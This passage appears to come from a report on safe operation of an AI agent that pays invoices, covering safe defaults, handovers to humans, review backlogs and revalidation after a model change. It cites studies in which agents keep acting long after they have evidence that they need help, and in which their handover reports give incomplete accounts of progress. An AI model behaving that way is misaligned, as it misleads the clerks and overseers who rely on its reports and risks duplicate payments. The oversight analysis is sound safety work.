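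A redefined flag persists after a rollback, so an agent that tried again would read the same flag and make the same payment unless the harness included an instruction not to rely on `approved`. A person would have to ask the bank or the suppliers to return the money for the seven invoices already paid.

### Safe defaults

When a dependency fails, a system can stop or carry on with a default value, and both can do harm. Cloudflare (2025), which carries traffic for many websites, described an outage on 18 November 2025 in which both happened. After its engineers changed the permissions on a database, a query began to return duplicate rows, which pushed a file used to detect bots over a limit of 200 entries.

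Cloudflare was running two versions of the software that read this file. The newer version crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older version produced no errors but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many legitimate visitors.

The fault was also intermittent. The query produced a new file every five minutes, and at first the file was faulty only if the query ran on an updated part of the database. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. About three hours after the first errors, they stopped producing new files and restored an old one. An operator who resumes an agent after one good response could also misread an intermittent fault.

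Cloudflare wrote in *Code Orange* (2025), its plan to prevent a repeat, that validated defaults could have spared most or all customers. By 2026, its systems used the last configuration known to work where possible. Otherwise, each system either let traffic through or blocked it, depending on whether reduced service was better than none.

If an invoice's approval flag is doubtful, the harness should mark it as "unknown" and leave the invoice for a clerk. If the harness treated the flag as "true", the agent would pay unchecked invoices, and if it treated the flag as "false", the agent might send correct ones back to suppliers. The agent could use the last known value for a supplier's bank account, but a new invoice has no earlier approval to fall back on.

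### What the reviewer needs

Agents can keep working long after they have evidence that they need outside help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repair tasks with obstacles, such as a source folder that the agent could not edit. In runs where only outside help could remove the obstacle, the agents gathered enough evidence of this 98.6% of the time, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made 39 more tool calls on average, and 34.0% of the runs used up the budget of 80 steps.

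Adding a tool for handing the task to a human, with instructions for using it, cut that share to 6.7%. It also led to ten premature handovers, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, on faults that would have cleared after two failed calls. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool. In a separate test, where a script removed the obstacle after a handover, reminders from the harness raised the model's rate of completed repairs from 7.6% to 21.8%. These obstacles caused explicit errors or other visible signs, whereas the redefined flag gives an agent much less reason to stop.

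Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the language models tested, rate 3,149 of the handover reports. It rated 74.1% of them sufficient for the recipient to act on. Nearly all the reports included the obstacle, the help needed and the condition for resuming, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress. GPT-5.6 Terra wasn't told which model had written each report, but it gave its own reports the highest ratings.

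An incomplete account of progress is especially dangerous in a payment run, because a clerk who doesn't know that seven invoices have been paid may pay them again. The report should include the original invoice records and list completed payments with their bank references. It should also name the assumption in doubt, such as "an employee has checked this invoice", and a source that can test it without relying on the flag. The condition for resuming might be that the platform has confirmed which suppliers it approves automatically.

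### One change, many deferrals

The agent normally defers 400 invoices a month, or 20 per working day. Suppose the clerks can handle 25 a day. If the buyer halts all automatic payments, the other 600 invoices a month bring the daily load to 50, and the backlog grows by 25 a day. After ten working days, 250 invoices are waiting. Once the agent resumes, the clerks can handle only five extra invoices a day, so clearing the backlog takes another 50 working days.

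If the buyer can identify the affected suppliers, only about three more invoices a day need review, and the clerks can keep up. The harness should therefore group deferrals with the same suspected cause, so one person can ask the platform about the flag before clerks work through hundreds of separate reports.

A backlog can also raise the threshold for a handover. If late fees raise the cost of a handover from €20 to €60, the probability of a change must reach about 10%, rather than 2%, to justify one. The buyer should then send the clerks the invoices with the largest expected losses first.

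Halting one agent can halt others. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose blocking every agent that depends, directly or indirectly, on one that has failed its tests. In their simulation of 17 agents, one agent's failure blocked six others. This stops bad results from spreading, but it could add the work of those six agents to the reviewers' queue.

Resuming work can itself cause an overload. After Cloudflare restored the old file, a backlog of login attempts and automatic retries overwhelmed its customer dashboard for most of an hour. A buyer should therefore release held invoices in small batches, which also lets the buyer stop again if the first batch contains errors.

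### Returning to service

Before the agent pays affected suppliers again, the buyer needs calibration data from after the change, which it can collect during the halt. While clerks decide the invoices, the agent can process the same ones without paying them, and the harness can record what the agent would have done.

An agent with a true error rate of 1% would earn a certificate that its error rate is below 2%, at 95% confidence, only 22% of the time if it were tested on the minimum sample of 149 accepted invoices with no errors allowed. Tests with larger samples allow some errors and are less likely to reject a good agent.

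| Accepted invoices checked | Errors allowed | Chance that an agent with 1% errors passes |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 22% |
| 600 | 6 | 61% |
| 1,200 | 15 | 84% |

The buyer should fix the sample size in advance, since an ordinary confidence bound assumes the results are checked only once. If a clerk is wrong on 2% of invoices, even a perfect agent would disagree with the clerk on 2% and would usually fail the test. A second person should therefore settle each disagreement using a source other than the flag, and also check some invoices on which the agent and the clerk agree.

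The agent may be able to resume sooner for some suppliers. Suppose the platform names the suppliers it now approves automatically. Suppose also that 540 of the 600 old calibration invoices, including 5 of the 6 errors, came from other suppliers. If nothing has changed for those other suppliers, the old data still give a bound of about 1.9%, and the agent can resume paying them at once. Only about 60 accepted invoices a month come from the affected suppliers, so collecting even 149 would take two and a half months.

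Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a stricter procedure for changes to the language model. When the provider releases a new version, the operator suspends the agent at once and discards the old baseline for monitoring the agent's written reasoning. The agent can return only after it has passed a new set of behavioural tests and has a new baseline. The highest-risk agents need at least 500 samples of reasoning, and people must review at least 10% of them. The proposal allows no exceptions for agents in the top two of its three risk tiers.

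This is still a proposal. The accompanying simulation used artificial data in place of real reasoning and did not include a model update. The procedure also never starts if the provider updates the model without announcing it. Similar reasoning doesn't guarantee a similar error rate, since an agent could reason about `approved` exactly as before and still pay the wrong invoices. The buyer would therefore also need to test selective risk.

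The procedure would also cause a lot of downtime if updates were frequent. If a provider released a new version every three months and revalidation took two months, the agent would work only one month in three. Keeping the agent on the old version during the tests would avoid most of that downtime, for as long as the provider still offered that version.
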